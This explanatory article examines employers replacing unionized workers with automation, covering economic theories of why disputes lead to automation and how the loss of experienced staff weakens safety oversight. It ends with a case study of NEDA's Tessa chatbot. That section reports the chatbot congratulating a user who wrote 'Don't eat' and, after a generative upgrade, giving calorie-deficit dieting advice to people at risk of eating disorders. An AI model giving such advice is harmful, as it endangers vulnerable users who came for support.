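# AI deployment in labor disputes and its effects on safety oversight

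## What it means to use automation in a labor dispute, and why safety is involved

A labor dispute is a conflict between an employer and its workers over pay, conditions or union recognition, whether or not anyone goes on strike. Employers have sometimes brought in machines soon after such a conflict. Now that AI systems can do office and service work, some have announced a switch to software shortly after their staff organized, struck or complained. Some of the better-known cases involve the staff of an eating-disorder helpline and the content moderators who review posts for social media companies.

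These episodes raise the question of whether the dispute causes the automation or only precedes it. They also raise the question of whether an organization that loses experienced workers also loses the knowledge and channels through which people notice and report dangers.

Automation in a labor dispute can affect safety through a chain of causes. The dispute leads an employer to automate, automation removes experienced workers, and their removal weakens the supervision that keeps an operation safe. Any of these links can be missing even when the others are present. The employer might have automated on the same date without a dispute. It might automate some tasks and retrain the people who did them, or stop hiring but keep its experienced workers. Experienced workers can also leave without making the operation less safe, if they did little to catch hazards or if new equipment catches hazards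 more reliably.

The effect on safety depends less on motive than one might expect, since a layoff planned five years ago removes the same people as one done out of spite. Motive probably still matters a little, because workers who feel punished have little reason to help with a careful handover, and an employer who singles out people who complain may be removing the people who report hazards.

Plans to automate can also contribute to a labor dispute. Stan (2026) reported in *Hyundai robot strike* that workers at the carmaker had voted by 92% to authorize a strike, demanding a veto over the robots that Hyundai planned for its factories. Someone who knew only that the strike vote came before the robots would wrongly conclude that the dispute led to the automation.

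### Unions, bargaining and strikes

An employer recognizes a union when it accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union bargains for a group of workers. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs union elections. According to the NLRB's *Your Right to Form a Union*, the board holds a vote once at least 30% of the workers have signed cards or a petition, and it certifies the union if a majority of those voting choose it. An employer can also recognize a union without an election, typically after seeing signed cards from a majority of the workers. If the employer refuses, the workers can petition for a vote or, according to the government leaflet *Basic Steps to Forming a Union* (2024), may be able to strike for recognition.

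Once a union has recognition, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over pay and working conditions. In this process, called collective bargaining, the union negotiates on behalf of all the workers it represents, seeking a contract that covers them. The employer doesn't have to agree to the union's terms, so a contract can come years after recognition. Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York won their union election on April 1, 2022. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim et al., 2026) reports that they still had no first contract. Workers in that position have a recognized union but no contract clause on automation to enforce.

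About 16.5 million American workers, or 11.2%, had union representation in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The share was about 36% in education, training and library jobs, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Many disputes over AI in offices will therefore involve people who are only starting to organize, or who have complained together without a union.

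A strike gives workers leverage because it stops output while the employer still has to pay rent and debts and meet delivery promises. The strikers lose their wages at the same time, so the terms of a settlement depend partly on which side can hold out longer. Anything that lets the employer keep operating without the strikers strengthens the employer's position. According to Reiber and colleagues, digital technology can do this by helping employers find replacement workers, letting them reroute work to other sites, and reducing the replacements' workload. In their account, Amazon used its gig-work app to replace striking workers, and Boston University's online course system held much of the course data of its striking teachers. Neither case required a machine to do the strikers' jobs. Reiber and colleagues are labor organizers as well as researchers, and they chose to leave out employers'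 statements, so both cases are told from the workers' side.

Experience is part of this leverage, because a worker who knows things about the job that nobody has written down is hard to replace, even for a week. The same knowledge often keeps the operation safe, which is one reason questions about industrial relations and safety often arise together.

### Four ways a dispute and automation can be related

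Retaliation is action an employer takes against workers because they organized, struck or complained. Automation counts as retaliation when the employer does it to punish or get rid of those workers and would not otherwise have automated their jobs. Labor law limits this, but the limits depend on proof of motive.

An employer can also use automation as a threat in bargaining, by telling workers that machines will do their work if they reject an offer. The threat may succeed without the employer installing any machines, in which case it won't show up in data on equipment or layoffs. It is also hard to tell from an honest forecast. A manager who warns that a 20% raise would make machines cheaper than staff may be bluffing or may be reporting an actual calculation.

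An employer can automate to prevent future disputes without holding a grudge over past ones. It has learned from a strike, its own or a competitor's, how much a stoppage costs, and decides to depend less on workers who can strike. It may start at a site where nobody has ever struck. Workers who lose their jobs this way may see little difference from retaliation, but new managers who had no part in the earlier dispute would have the same reason to automate.

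The timing can also be a coincidence, when an employer chooses the technology before a dispute begins and installs it after the dispute has started. The dispute and the automation may also share a cause. A company with falling revenue might freeze wages, which leads to a dispute, and also cut staff through automation, which then looks like a response to the dispute.

Real cases mix these. A strike can bring an existing automation plan forward by two years, or widen it from one department to three. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the dispute changed the decision to automate, the date, the number of jobs affected, or the choice of workers, rather than only whether it caused the automation.

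### Five tests for a case

The first evidence to consider is timing, because it is usually public. A short gap between a union vote and an automation announcement invites suspicion that the company is responding to the vote, but it can also suggest that the plan came first. A company rarely chooses, buys and tests a serious replacement for skilled staff within a few days. Either the project was under way before the vote, or the replacement is not ready to do the work, in which case deploying it is a safety concern in its own right.

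Dated budgets, supplier contracts, pilot projects and board minutes can show that a plan to automate existed before the dispute, which helps to separate those possibilities. The quality of the plan matters, since many companies mention automation in a presentation or study its feasibility without deciding to adopt it. An early date also does not rule out labor motives, because an employer that can predict disputes can plan around them. Reiber and colleagues describe leaked documents showing that Amazon ranked the stores of its grocery chain, Whole Foods, by their risk of unionizing before organizing had got far. A plan that predates the dispute is therefore much stronger evidence against retaliation than against prevention.

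In principle, simple arithmetic can show whether automation would have saved money without the dispute. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, the union's demand would raise that to $56,000, and the employer expects strikes to cost another $2,000 per job per year.

- If the machine costs $47,000 a year for the same work, it paid before anyone complained. The dispute may have affected the date, but the employer had a reason to automate without it.
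- If the machine costs $54,000, it pays only because of the wage demand.
- If it costs $65,000, neither wages nor strike losses explain the purchase. Retaliation becomes a live explanation, as does a wish to warn other sites, or a bad forecast.

Outsiders seldom see these numbers, and employers may calculate them after the decision. Prices also change, so a system that was too expensive last spring may be worth buying this autumn regardless of what the union did in between.

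Another test is to compare the workers the employer dismissed with people doing similar work that the same software could also do. If the organized office closes and an unorganized office with the same tasks stays open, cost alone is a poor explanation. The choice of whom to dismiss is not evidence of motive if only the organized group ever did the task, because any employer automating that task would have dismissed them.

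Last, one has to check who or what does the work afterwards. Sometimes a machine does it, but often a smaller outsourced team does it using software. Sometimes the work goes to a contractor in a cheaper country or to gig workers, and AI is mainly the public explanation. Replacing workers with other people may still be retaliation, but it is weak evidence that disputes cause automation. The distinction also matters for safety, because an outsourced reviewer can still exercise human judgment but may not know the site or whom to call.

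### What experienced workers know, and whom they can tell

Tacit safety knowledge is what experienced workers know about hazards and abnormal cases but have not written down. Escalation capacity is the staff's ability to notice a danger, report it and get someone with authority to act on it. An invented example shows how an organization can lose both while its paperwork stays intact.

A cold-storage warehouse has four technicians who look after a refrigeration plant that runs on ammonia, a toxic gas. A binder of procedures covers what to do at each alarm, which valve to close, and when to evacuate. The senior technician also knows things that are not in the binder. One compressor rattles for a day or so before its seal leaks, while every gauge still reads normal. Truck exhaust sets off the gas alarm by the loading dock most mornings, so an alarm there at night should be treated as urgent.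 The duty manager will not shut the plant down on a technician's word, but the regional engineer will, and can be reached by phone.

The company replaces the four with a monitoring system and a contractor on call. The binder is still on the shelf, and everything in it is correct. But the warehouse has lost tacit knowledge, because nobody now listens for the rattle or distrusts the gauges when they are quiet. It has also lost escalation capacity, because the contractor might well hear something odd but has never met the regional engineer. The warehouse may run for months without showing any sign of either loss, because normal operation requires neither tacit knowledge nor escalation.

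The company could have asked the technicians to write down what they knew, but this would have captured only some of it. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in its 2003 guidance *Organisational change and major accident hazards* that most sites depend on unrecorded skills, relationships and activities, and recommends capturing them by talking to the people involved. Podgórski (2010), in *The Use of Tacit Knowledge in Occupational Safety and Health Management Systems*, is less hopeful about how much this can recover, because people are often unaware of what they know, and some of the knowledge lies in the relations between team members, so no single person could describe it all. Both positions suggest that the method works best with willing people and enough time, which a company tends to lack when it dismisses workers in the middle of a dispute.

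None of this makes automation unsafe in itself. HSE lists more automation among the measures that can compensate for the risks of a reorganization, and a vibration sensor on that compressor might detect the fault before any technician could. But HSE does complain, in *Why is organisational change an issue?*, that companies usually analyze staff cuts less thoroughly than changes to plant.

The 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two workers and injured eight, shows what such cuts can involve and how hard their effects are to prove. Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, a page by a former HSE inspector, describes how the operator, Esso, moved its experienced engineers from the plant to Melbourne in 1992 and later reduced the number of supervisors. Esso did not carry out the risk assessment that its own rules required for these changes. The official inquiry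 thought an assessment might have exposed weaknesses in operators' knowledge and in communication, but called the link between that omission and the accident "hard to evaluate".

### Human oversight

When the new equipment makes decisions, someone usually has the job of watching it. Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by people who can understand, correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and counts escalating a decision to someone else as a form of intervention. To intervene, an overseer needs to understand enough to recognize a problem and have enough control to act on it. Much of that understanding comes from tacit safety knowledge. Escalation capacity gives more control to people who cannot stop the system themselves.

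Supervising a system is different from approving its decisions one by one, though people often confuse the two. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the approver to a gate and the supervisor to a switch. If the warehouse software can restart a compressor only after a person clicks "approve", that person is a gate, usually called a "human in the loop". If the software restarts compressors by itself while a person watches and can halt it, that person is a switch, and the plant keeps running if they do nothing.

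Requiring a person to approve each action is sometimes safer, but a person who approves three hundred restarts a shift without the time or knowledge to judge them adds very little oversight. Baum and Laux do not count such a person as an overseer, and they argue that a well-prepared supervisor with a working stop button can protect people better than a formal approval step. An employer can therefore truthfully say after a layoff that a human still approves every decision, even if there is much less oversight than before.

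Gaube and colleagues distinguish three groups that oversee AI systems: people who correct single outputs in real time, developers who look for patterns across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce rules. An organization that loses its front-line staff may keep the other two groups. They may catch a slow decline in the system's accuracy that no individual technician would see, but they are badly placed to catch a leak on the night it happens.

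Formal authority is not enough either. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, the information needed to judge the system's output, real power to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that operators can use this power only if they do not fear consequences for doing so, and it treats stable contracts and fair wages as part of the groundwork. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes expertise in the relevant field and the authority to stop an entire system "without risk of reprisal".

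Because of that last condition, a labor dispute can weaken oversight even when the employer dismisses nobody with special knowledge. The remaining technicians may know the plant well and have the stop button within reach, but if they have just watched colleagues lose their jobs after complaining, they have a reason to hesitate before pressing it.

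## Economic theory: why a dispute could lead an employer to automate

The simplest reason for an employer to automate after a dispute is that a raise has made a machine cheaper than a worker. Theorists have paid more attention to employers who automate even though the machine costs more. One explanation is that the machine frees the employer from having to bargain, and another is that managers want control over how the work is done. According to a rival theory, automation goes fastest where workers have a strong say and get on well with management.

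### The holdup model

Holdup is one party's power to demand more once the other has made an investment it cannot recover. A carmaker's presses for stamping car bodies have little use outside the car industry, so few others would buy them. If the workers walk out, the company still has to pay for idle presses. Workers can therefore demand more after the presses arrive than they could before.

Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, uses this idea to model the choice between workers and robots. The firm first decides how much to spend on buildings and machinery, then hires workers and bargains over their pay. If the talks fail, the firm produces nothing and loses part of what it spent. It can avoid this by choosing robots at the start, because in the model robots do the work alone and there is no wage to negotiate.

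For a firm that chooses workers, bargaining leads to this wage:

w = β[p·f(k) − r·k·(1−σ)]

- w is the wage. For simplicity, each firm hires one worker.
- β (beta) is the worker's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1.
- k is the amount of capital, meaning buildings and equipment, and r is the cost of each unit of it. The firm's whole capital bill is r·k.
- f(k) is what the worker produces with that capital, and p is the price of each unit produced. The firm's revenue is p·f(k).
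- σ (sigma) is the fraction of the capital bill that the firm loses if production does not go ahead. Economists call this part of the investment "sunk".

The term in brackets is the two sides' joint gain from agreeing. It equals the revenue minus r·k·(1−σ), the part of its capital cost that the firm would recover without an agreement. The worker gets a fraction β of this gain. When σ is high, the firm can recover little of its capital cost, so it loses more by walking away and the wage rises.

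An invented example, simpler than Presidente's model, shows how this can lead to automation. Suppose a worker produces output worth 200 using capital that costs 100. The firm could instead use a machine that makes the same output at a total cost of 150, for a profit of 50.

| Bargaining power (β) | Sunk fraction (σ) | Wage | Profit with a worker | Profit with the machine | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
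| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 50 | Machine |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 50 | Worker |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 70 | 50 | Worker |

In the first row, the wage is 0.4 × (200 − 50) = 60 and the firm keeps 200 − 100 − 60 = 40, so it does better with the machine. In the second row, the firm could recover the full cost of its equipment, which lowers the wage to 40 and makes the worker the better choice. In the third row, half the investment is at risk again, but the worker has too little bargaining power to gain much from it.

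The firm's choice in the first row is wasteful. With a worker, the plant creates a surplus of 100 for the two sides to share, and with the machine it creates only 50. The firm prefers the machine because it keeps the whole 50. Calling this wasteful assumes, as Presidente's model does, that the worker would earn nothing elsewhere. If the worker could earn 55 in another job, the firm and the worker would be better off in total with the machine.

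Both sides would also prefer a wage of 45 to the machine, since the firm would then make 55 and the worker would have a job. But a worker who promises in advance to accept 45 can still demand 60 once the firm has bought the equipment. A contract that fixes pay and rules out strikes until the equipment has paid for itself would solve this problem. In this theory, then, the employer's concern is that workers cannot credibly promise not to use their bargaining power. An employer may therefore worry less about a union with a long contract than about an unorganized workforce that could walk out at any time.

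In the example, a β of 0.6 would make the firm automate even with no sunk costs. In Presidente's full model, firms can also adjust how much they invest, and with no sunk costs (σ = 0), the point at which robots become profitable doesn't depend on β. This difference matters for testing the model, because bargaining power then leads to robots only in combination with sunk costs. The model also predicts that where labor is strong, firms will buy less of the equipment that needs workers to run it.

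Robots could also be a sunk investment, but Presidente argues that firms can reprogram them for other tasks, sell them second-hand or rent them, and that the engineers and specialists who work alongside them tend to have less conflict with management. The last point seems the weakest, because a few technicians who can stop an automated plant may each have more bargaining power than the assemblers they replaced.

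No one strikes in the model, because both sides know how strong the other is and settle. A strike could still lead an employer to automate if it changed the employer's estimate of β. For example, if an employer believed β was 0.2 and raised its estimate to 0.4 after losing a strike, the profit it expects from its next worker-run plant would fall from 70 to 40, and the machine would become the better choice.

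However, the employer would do better to wait until its existing equipment needs replacing. Switching now would mean losing 50 on the old equipment and paying 150 for the machine, which leaves nothing, whereas paying the higher wage leaves 40. Holdup is therefore a poor explanation for why an employer would dismiss its staff a week after a union vote, unless the new system can use what the firm already owns.

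### The threat effect

In the example so far, the firm had to choose between the worker and the machine at the start. Now suppose it could also install the machine after wage talks broke down. It would then break even (200 − 50 − 150 = 0) instead of losing 50. This better fallback reduces the amount the two sides are bargaining over from 150 to 100, and the wage falls from 60 to 40. The firm makes 60 with the worker, more than it would make with the machine, so it never installs the machine. The firm would choose the machine from the start only if it cost less than about 133.

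The option to automate lowers wages even when no one uses it, which economists call the threat effect. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, model this effect for a whole economy. In their model, a firm with an unfilled job learns each period what it would cost to automate that job. If the cost is low enough, the firm adopts a robot, and otherwise it advertises for a worker. Because the firm can try again to automate next period, an unfilled job is worth more to it, and it can more easily turn away an applicant who asks for high pay. The option also encourages firms to create more openings, so automation can hold down wages and raise employment at once.

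Leduc and Liu model individual job seekers, with no unions or strikes. Their model fitted US data much worse when they let firms automate filled jobs instead of vacancies. Applying their result to a dispute with existing staff is therefore an extrapolation, though the bargaining logic is the same.

A union could make the effect larger or smaller. Its members have higher wages to lose, but they are also better placed to challenge an empty threat. Early statistical results are mixed. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) finds a larger effect on US wages where unions are stronger, while *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) finds that exposure to robots increased employers' power in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker.

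### Control over the work

Both of these theories treat the worker as someone who produces output and asks for a wage. Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* focused more on who decides how the work is done. He argued that managers try to separate the planning of work from its execution. Once the planning happens in an office, managers can hire lower-paid workers to carry it out, and workers can no longer control the pace by being the only ones who know how to do the job.

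The historian David Noble looked for this motive in the design of automatic machine tools. *Forces of Production* (Noble 2011, first published in 1984) describes two ways that engineers found after the Second World War to automate the cutting of metal parts. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape then controlled the machine to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer turned a drawing of the part into coded instructions without needing a machinist. Noble compares the first to a piano roll that captures a pianist's performance, and the second to the punched cards of a loom.

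General Electric developed its record-playback system in Schenectady, New York, shortly after a strike that closed all its US plants. The strike lasted from January to March 1946 and ended with a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. By 1947 the system could reproduce parts to within a thousandth of an inch, but machine builders and aircraft companies showed little interest, and after 1949 General Electric put its effort into numerical control. Engineers who had worked on these systems later told Noble that record-playback let machinists control speeds and output. Numerical control gave that power to management, and one engineer asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

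The strike had less to do with this than one might assume from the dates. The engineers at General Electric took inspiration from a magazine article, and numerical control came from a different company, whose owner was trying to cut accurate templates for helicopter blades. The argument for a labor motive depends on which system managers preferred once they could choose.

Cost and precision can explain much of that preference, as Noble concedes. The Air Force wanted shapes too complex for any machinist to cut by hand, and record-playback copied any error in the original. The Air Force also paid for companies to buy numerical control and learn to use it. According to a reference article from EBSCO, skilled machinists were also in short supply, a problem the Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned about as early as 1947. Noble replies that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking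 jobs. That is a fair answer for the ordinary machine shop, but it doesn't address the complex parts the Air Force was paying for.

In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, criticized Noble's argument. He wrote that small shops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, agreed that Noble overstated the loss of skill but disputed Kuttner's claim that small shops had most of the machines. A 1983 survey had found 60% of them in plants with more than 100 employees.

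Another possible explanation is that managers did want control, but only because it was profitable. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), Noble objects that this makes the theory impossible to test, since a machine that raises output and a machine that breaks workers' resistance look alike on a balance sheet. The most useful evidence for his side would then be a case in which managers gave up money to keep control, and he offers one. A company let machine operators work without foremen or a punch clock and gave them some training in programming. Turnover, absenteeism and scrap all fell, but after a few years the company ended the experiment when the union wanted to extend it. One case can't establish a general theory, but this one is hard to explain by cost and precision.

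### Worker voice

Kuttner's experience suggests a different theory, in which automation depends on workers' help, so worker voice can speed it up. Worker voice means having a say in how the firm is run, through a union or a works council, which is an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation or a share in decisions.

An employer needs its workers' unwritten knowledge to set up a new system, but workers have little reason to share it if they expect to be dismissed afterwards. Learning to run the new system also takes effort, which is wasted if the job disappears a year later. This is in effect a hold-up problem, because the employer no longer needs to reward workers for their knowledge once they have handed it over.

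Representation can make the employer's promises believable. Suppose the workers' help would cut the cost of the machine in the earlier example from 150 to 110, and the employer offers them 25 in return, as retraining and pay in their new jobs. The employer would make 65 instead of 50, and the workers would get 25 instead of nothing. They will accept only if they expect to receive the 25 afterwards, which is easier to believe when a union can enforce the agreement. *Social Choice in Machine Design* includes an example from Norway, where the law required companies to work with the union on new technology, and where machine operators trained as programmers.

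The theory works best when automation still leaves useful jobs for the workers who helped with it. If a system can do everything they did, the employer can offer them little except severance pay, and they again have a good reason to keep quiet.

Holdup and worker voice both predict more automation where worker representation is strong, so a positive correlation between unions and robots doesn't show which explanation is right. The quality of relations between workers and managers helps distinguish them. Presidente himself cites research by Belloc and colleagues in which representation was more strongly linked to robot adoption where workers and managers cooperated more, which fits the voice explanation better.

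### When the technology is rented AI

These theories are mostly based on factories, and several of their assumptions change when a company rents AI by the month. Office equipment is easy to reuse or sell, so σ is low and the motive for automating in Presidente's model is weaker. One could extend the model to other losses from a stoppage, such as a client who leaves after a missed deadline, but these are harder to measure than the resale value of machinery.

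Subscription software should strengthen the threat effect, because a firm can start using it quickly and cancel if it fails. The firm can also try the software on a few tasks before a labor contract expires, without building anything. But automating a whole job can still be expensive. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models AI as a fee for each task plus an integration cost that rises as the firm moves on to harder tasks. An employer can therefore credibly threaten to automate the easy part of a job long before it can replace the whole job.

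An employer that automates also has to bargain with the software's vendor, which sets a price and can raise it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites work by Athey and Scott Morton on how a supplier's pricing affects both adoption and the wages of displaced workers. In the first row of the example, a vendor without competitors could raise its price from 150 to nearly 160 before the firm went back to workers. If the firm had dismissed its experienced staff and replacing them would cost 15, the vendor could charge nearly 175. Unless the employer could easily switch vendors, it would face a holdup problem with the vendor instead of with its workers.

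In Presidente's model, robots replace workers completely, but many AI systems still need someone to check their output. If the work must stop when the checkers strike, the checkers have bargaining power. An employer who automated to escape workers' bargaining power has a reason to choose a system that needs fewer skilled overseers, or to let the system run without them. None of these models includes the resulting loss of safety.

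### What each theory predicts

Automation can also spread without a dispute, and a test of whether disputes cause it needs to allow for that. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only a fraction of the sales lost when that worker has less to spend. Competing firms therefore automate more than is good even for their owners, whether or not workers organize.

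| Theory | Where to expect automation | What a dispute changes | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdup | Strong labor and equipment that is hard to resell | The employer learns how strong its workers are and automates at the next investment | Strikes have the same effect where little investment is sunk |
| Threat effect | Often nowhere, although wages fall in jobs that are easy to automate | Employers talk about machines in bargaining and settle for lower raises | Wages do not respond when a cheap substitute appears |
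| Control | Skilled workers decide the pace and method of work | Managers choose systems that move decisions away from those workers, even at extra cost | Managers choose the cheaper system when it leaves workers in charge |
| Worker voice | Strong representation and good relations | A bitter dispute slows adoption or makes it go badly | Adoption goes equally well without workers' cooperation |
| Competition alone | Large savings and many rivals | Nothing | Organized sites automate sooner than similar unorganized ones |

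The theories also differ about who remains after automation. An employer worried about holdup gains most from replacing the workers it depends on most, who often have the most tacit safety knowledge. An employer that wants control may keep those workers but take decisions away from them, including the decision to stop a machine. In the worker-voice theory, experienced staff stay and help set up the new system, so they can point out its hazards before it is running.

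## Case reports: AI replacing workers who had organized

### The eating-disorder helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. A few paid associates trained and supervised the volunteers who answered calls, texts and online messages. One of the associates, Abbie Harper, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* that they also monitored every emergency and took over the conversation if necessary. The helpline therefore relied on these few people for much of its ability to escalate emergencies.

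In late summer 2022 the associates petitioned management for more staff, better training and opportunities for promotion, but not for higher pay. Around Thanksgiving they asked NEDA to recognize their union. NEDA refused, and on January 4, 2023 the union petitioned the NLRB for an election, which it won.

According to the official election record, NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), the staff's union votes were counted on March 17 and the NLRB certified the union on March 27. On March 31, NEDA's board chair told the staff on a call that the charity would wind down the helpline, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1," according to a recording that reporters obtained for WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Tessa was a chatbot on NEDA's website. Some reports say NEDA announced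 the dismissals two weeks after the staff unionized, counting from the vote count, and others say four days, counting from the certification.

The helpline also seems to have closed twice, in May and on June 1. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*, this is because the phone number already played a recorded message in late May, while people could still reach a human through the online chat, which NEDA planned to end on June 1.

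Reports differ on how many people lost their jobs. Harper wrote that NEDA dismissed "all four of us", WHYY counted five, and Gizmodo counted six. The election record lists five eligible voters, with four votes for the union and one void ballot. The voting group excluded supervisors and managers, so a count of all paid helpline staff could be higher than five. The number of active union members could be lower. Turnover was also high. Five is the safest count of the workers the union represented.

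### NEDA's reasons and the workers' reply

NEDA denied that the decision had anything to do with the union. It told WHYY's reporters that contacts had more than doubled after the pandemic began, and that many of the people contacting it were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. Its volunteers had no crisis training. NEDA also told them that it now counted as a mandated reporter, with a legal duty to report dangers such as child abuse, and that this had raised its insurance premiums. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of initial contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer.

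The workers described much the same pressure. Harper reported that contacts had risen 107% and that those about suicide, self-harm and child protection had nearly tripled. She and her colleagues wanted NEDA to hire and train people, but it closed the service. The charity's reasons are hard to dismiss as a pretext because its opponents had been raising the same problems for months, though an employer can have a real problem and still choose the solution that gets rid of a union.

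The four-day gap is weaker evidence than it seems. NEDA had known about the union since Thanksgiving, four months before the call. Closing a service that nearly 70,000 people had contacted the previous year would normally take legal advice and a board decision, so NEDA probably decided before the certification, though it could still have decided after the request for recognition.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the decision followed a three-year review by the board, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Such a review would have started in about 2020, well before the petition. But the board may not have decided on closure until later, so a board paper from early 2022 recommending it would be much stronger evidence for NEDA than Thompson's statement. The union said that managers had harassed and intimidated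 the associates ever since their petition. If true, this is evidence of hostility before the closure, but the claim, like Thompson's, comes from only one side of the dispute.

NEDA had a financial reason to close the helpline with or without a union. It had helped fund Tessa's development years earlier but paid nothing to the company that now ran the chatbot, while the helpline cost it salaries and insurance. Meeting the associates' request for more staff would have increased the saving from closure, but closure would have saved money even before they asked.

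NEDA had no similar workers to compare with the associates, because the helpline was its only direct service and everyone eligible to join the union worked there. NEDA kept sending people in crisis to Crisis Text Line, a separate charity that uses human volunteers. This fits NEDA's claim that it wanted to stop handling emergencies itself, but also suggests that it did not think software could handle them.

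NEDA gave conflicting accounts of who did the work afterwards. In March it told volunteers that it would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology". In late May a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline", and in June Thompson said that people had confused two separate decisions. The later account is more accurate about the software, since Tessa had never done the associates' job, but NEDA's board chair had presented Tessa to the staff as what would come next.

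The dispute reached the NLRB, but the board never ruled on it. The union's April 3 charge, listed in NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), accused the charity of unlawful dismissals and of refusing to bargain. On May 8 an individual filed a charge about discipline, listed in a separate docket, also called NLRB's *NEDA* (2023). The board approved the withdrawal of both charges on May 31. People withdraw charges because they have settled, have weak evidence, or no longer want to fight, so the withdrawals do not show who was right. Two days after the withdrawals, the union still accused NEDA of knowingly violating labor law, in a statement Harper published in *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do*.

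### What Tessa was built to do

Researchers at several universities built Tessa, with funding from NEDA, to deliver a short course on body image to people at risk of an eating disorder. Their randomized trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned 700 women at high risk to either the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, a small effect. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

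These are respectable results for a cheap program, but the trial compared Tessa with being on a waiting list, so it could not show whether Tessa was as good as a conversation with a person. It also tested prevention, but many people who contacted the helpline were already ill.

The developers knew that the chatbot, Tessa, could go wrong. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they read as many as 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies. Tessa praised users automatically, so when it asked for a small healthy-eating goal and one user answered "Don't eat", it congratulated the user on the hard work. The team rewrote the faulty replies. After many such changes, it found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments it reviewed from March 10, 2020 onward, about half of the total.

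Reading the transcripts took the reviewers no more than 60 hours in total over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing the reviews even after a chatbot was finished, because later software changes could introduce new problems. This kind of human oversight takes fairly little time, but somebody has to keep doing it and has to know when the software has changed.

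The study also depended on human help for people Tessa was not suitable for. The researchers excluded people who already seemed to have an eating disorder and gave them referral information that included NEDA's helpline. NEDA planned to keep the chatbot and close the helpline.

### How the chatbot changed, and who noticed

In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA, added generative AI to its chatbots. This let Tessa compose its own replies, where before it had chosen among replies that people had written in advance. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that the contract allowed the change, while Thompson said that nobody had consulted NEDA and that the charity believed it was still running the original system. As late as May 2023, NEDA's spokesperson told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script".

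*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the original version used an AI algorithm to adjust its replies. Chan and colleagues describe such an algorithm, but it only classified users' messages as positive, negative or unclear. This matters for oversight because a reviewer with enough time could read every possible reply from the old version, but not from the new one.

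Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing that NEDA was closing the helpline. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Doctors might give that advice to someone who needs to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for a person with anorexia. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA officials first posted that Maxwell's claims were a lie, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot offline on May 30, less than a day after receiving the screenshots and two days before the helpline was due to close completely.

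Thompson said Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, or 0.1%. That rate is a poor guide to a patient's risk. Many of the people writing to Tessa that weekend were testing it, so their questions were not typical. A conversation also contains many messages. If the unhealthy ones were spread evenly, someone who exchanged 50 messages would have had about a 5% chance of seeing at least one.

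In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, had already reported that Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. NEDA passed her screenshots on, and Cass quickly removed the wording, though Rauws and the original developers still disagree about who wrote it. Her report seems to conflict with Thompson's statement that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without a complaint to NEDA.

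Rauws also told WYSU's reporter that in early 2023 NEDA had notified Cass about an unsuitable answer from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If he is right, somebody at NEDA saw a problem with the feature months before Maxwell did, and the chief executive either never heard about it or didn't realize its significance.

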